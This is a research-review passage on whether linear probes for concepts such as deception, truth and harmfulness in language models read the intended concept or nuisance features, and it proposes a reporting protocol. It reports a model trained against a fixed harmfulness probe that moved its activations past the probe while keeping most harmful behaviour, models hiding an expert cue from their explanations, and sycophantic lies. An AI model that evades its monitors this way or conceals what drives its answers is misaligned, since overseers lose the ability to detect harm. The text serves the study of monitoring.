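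Some of the apparent variety in kinds of deception may be a nuisance effect. On one part of the honesty benchmark MASK, the generic probe had an AUROC of 0.374, which is below chance, while a probe built from prompts about lying under pressure had 0.697. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and gives a truthful answer that could hurt the company, and the generic probe flags the answer as deceptive. The probe may be missing a separate kind of deception, or it may be reading compliance with the role. Examples that separate truth from compliance would help decide between these explanations.

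Ying and colleagues found a similar mixture for truth. They wrote five kinds of true and false statements: definitional, factual, logical, ethical and those about a fictional world. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on lies told when a user asks the model to play a dishonest person. A single probe trained on all the data together did well on every kind, including the lies. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have some truth directions that work for every kind, some that work for only one, and others in between.

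A probe that works for every kind of truth needn't read anything that the kinds have in common. Suppose that true and false statements of kind *i* differ by a vector **a**ᵢ, and that these vectors are perpendicular to each other. Take the sum of all of them as the probe's direction:

**w** = **a**₁ + **a**₂ + … + **a**ₖ.

The score then differs between true and false statements of kind *i* by **w** · **a**ᵢ = |**a**ᵢ|², which is positive, so this probe separates truth from falsehood for every kind even though the model represents each kind separately. Ying and colleagues mention such a combination as one possible explanation of their general direction.

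None of this prevents a specificity test, which requires a clear labelling rule but doesn't require the model to have one unified concept. The choice of rule can greatly change the result. In the dishonest-person data, a true statement counts as a lie because the user expects a false one, and a probe trained with these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the other kinds of truth. Labelling the same data by literal truth would reverse the probe's direction and give an AUROC of about 0.72. Making the test standard would at least require researchers to publish their labelling rule.

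### Edits that change too much

Some concepts are so closely tied to a nuisance feature that an editor can't change one without changing the other, as Klein found with toxic comments about particular groups. Even among the negation edits that Klein's judges accepted, two language models later rated 12% to 22% as broken text or as having changed the opinion, its strength or a fact.

Other edits avoid confounds by design. *Legible Failures* (2026) gives a model a text that assigns an obligation to each of *K* entities, then asks about one of them. The researchers change only the entity named in the question. Every obligation stays in the same place, so a probe that reads only which obligations appear, or which came last, would be right 1/*K* of the time. The paper's probe beat that baseline on 15 of 16 models.

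Researchers can rarely edit a text to change its truth or harmfulness while holding everything else fixed. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) suggests a more modest requirement, that researchers match the nuisances that matter for the claim as closely as they can, then measure and report whatever still differs. When editing fails, researchers can also use reversed test sets and within-group shuffles, because both can use existing text.

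For evaluation awareness, even a perfect edit may not show what the probe reads, because format is legitimate evidence that the model is being tested. Researchers therefore have to write down the response they expect before running the edit.

### Training probes to pass

If developers know the tests in advance, they can train their probes for them, as von Klinski and colleagues did with their new probe. Fixing a known fault is legitimate, but passing the test is then poor evidence about whether the probe responds to any other nuisance variable.

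A researcher who fits 70 probes and keeps the one with the best score on a reversed set needs a fresh reversed set to evaluate it, because choosing a probe by its score on a set has the same effect as training it on that set.

The general problem is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a clear case in which the language model adapted rather than the probe. The model was trained to lower a fixed harmfulness probe's score, and it shifted its activations across the probe's boundary but kept most of the harmful behaviour. When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, the behaviour improved, and a newly trained probe could still detect harmfulness afterwards. For specificity tests, the equivalent of updating the probe is to write new tests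 after the developer has finished training.

### Specific probes and what the model uses

A probe can follow exactly the right concept while the model's output depends on something else. In *Legible Failures*, the probe could recover the right obligation even on questions the model had answered wrongly, so the activations contained information that didn't determine the answer.

The usual way to test whether a model uses what a probe reads is to remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the model gets worse. *Refit the Probe* uses a two-number activation to explain why this fails. The activation stores a fact *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first number. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*), so the old probe no longer works, but a new one can read *y* from the second number. The model's performance collapses if it relies on the first number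 and doesn't change if it relies on the second. The fact was still available in both cases, so neither outcome shows whether the model needs it.

In small models trained to track things like nested brackets, the paper also found that a new probe regained its accuracy after one direction was removed. In one case, the original probe scored 0.987 and the new one 0.988. A better test keeps removing directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compares the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. On two of the paper's three tasks, removing a single direction reduced the models' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing up to 100 of the 128 dimensions reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while random removal reduced it by less than 4%.

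This result has limits. In most combinations, some runs reached the cap of 100 directions before the probes fell to chance. The test also covers only information that a linear probe can read. And 100 directions probably contain much besides the target, so losing that other information may cause some of the damage.

Eftekharizadeh's evidence standard addresses that last problem. The experiments added a sentence before a multiple-choice question saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the models still used the expert's choice when writing their explanations. In one model, a direction recovered the named option with an R² of 0.95, and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a comparable random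 direction. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect.

Only the excess over the scrambled version counts as evidence that the model uses the concept:

excess = effect of the real direction − effect of the direction fitted to scrambled labels.

Eftekharizadeh treats a reliable excess as necessary but not sufficient for establishing that a model uses a concept. Without one, use is "not established", because the model might use the concept by a route the experiment didn't touch. Applying the same idea to *Refit the Probe* would mean removing the same number of directions fitted to scrambled labels, a stricter comparison than removing random directions.

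Ying and colleagues' results suggest that for truth, too, a direction can be useful for detection without being one the model uses to choose its answers. Pushing Llama 3.1 8B along most of the directions for a single kind of truth made it favour correct answers slightly more, but pushing it along the general direction made it favour them slightly less. The researchers suggest that general directions may be good for monitoring but not for steering. That limitation is acceptable to an operator who only wants an alarm, but it is a problem for anyone who claims to have found how a model decides to lie.

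### A reporting protocol

The following protocol is a synthesis, and no cited paper proposes it in this form. It is for anyone who claims that a probe reads a particular concept.

| Step | What to do | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Name the nuisances | Before training, state the rule for the labels, the plausible nuisances and the expected response to each | A classifier given only the named nuisances predicts held-out labels as well as the probe does |
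| Shuffle within groups | Retrain the probe many times on labels shuffled among examples with the same nuisance value, separately in the training and test data | Accuracy with the real labels falls within the range of the shuffled runs |
| Build a reversed test set | Test the finished probe where the concept and the nuisance disagree, and also on ordinary data | AUROC is not clearly above 0.5 on both |
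| Edit the target and the nuisance separately | Edit examples from both classes, in both directions, and make placebo edits of similar size | Target edits don't move the score the right way by clearly more than placebos do, or nuisance edits move it beyond the limit set in advance |
| Keep a held-out nuisance | Have someone other than the developer choose it, and test it once, after fixing the probe and its threshold | The probe fails the reversed set or the edits for this nuisance |

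The protocol also needs to include edits, because a probe that reads a mix of the concept and a nuisance variable can pass both the shuffle and reversed-set tests.

Every result needs an error estimate that includes the uncertainty of the correction. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, used probes to look for benchmark questions that had leaked into a model's training data, and subtracted the part of the signal that surface differences could explain. One result's *p*-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for how much the subtracted part varied between data splits.

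A failed shuffle means the study hasn't shown that the concept is readable beyond the nuisance. A failed reversed set or nuisance edit means the probe isn't specific with respect to that nuisance, although it may still be a useful monitor where the nuisance is stable. If the probe fails on the held-out nuisance, the developer can add that nuisance to the training data, but then has to hold out a new one. Each run of the protocol applies to only one probe on one language model, because the same training method has produced probes that pass on one model and fail on another.
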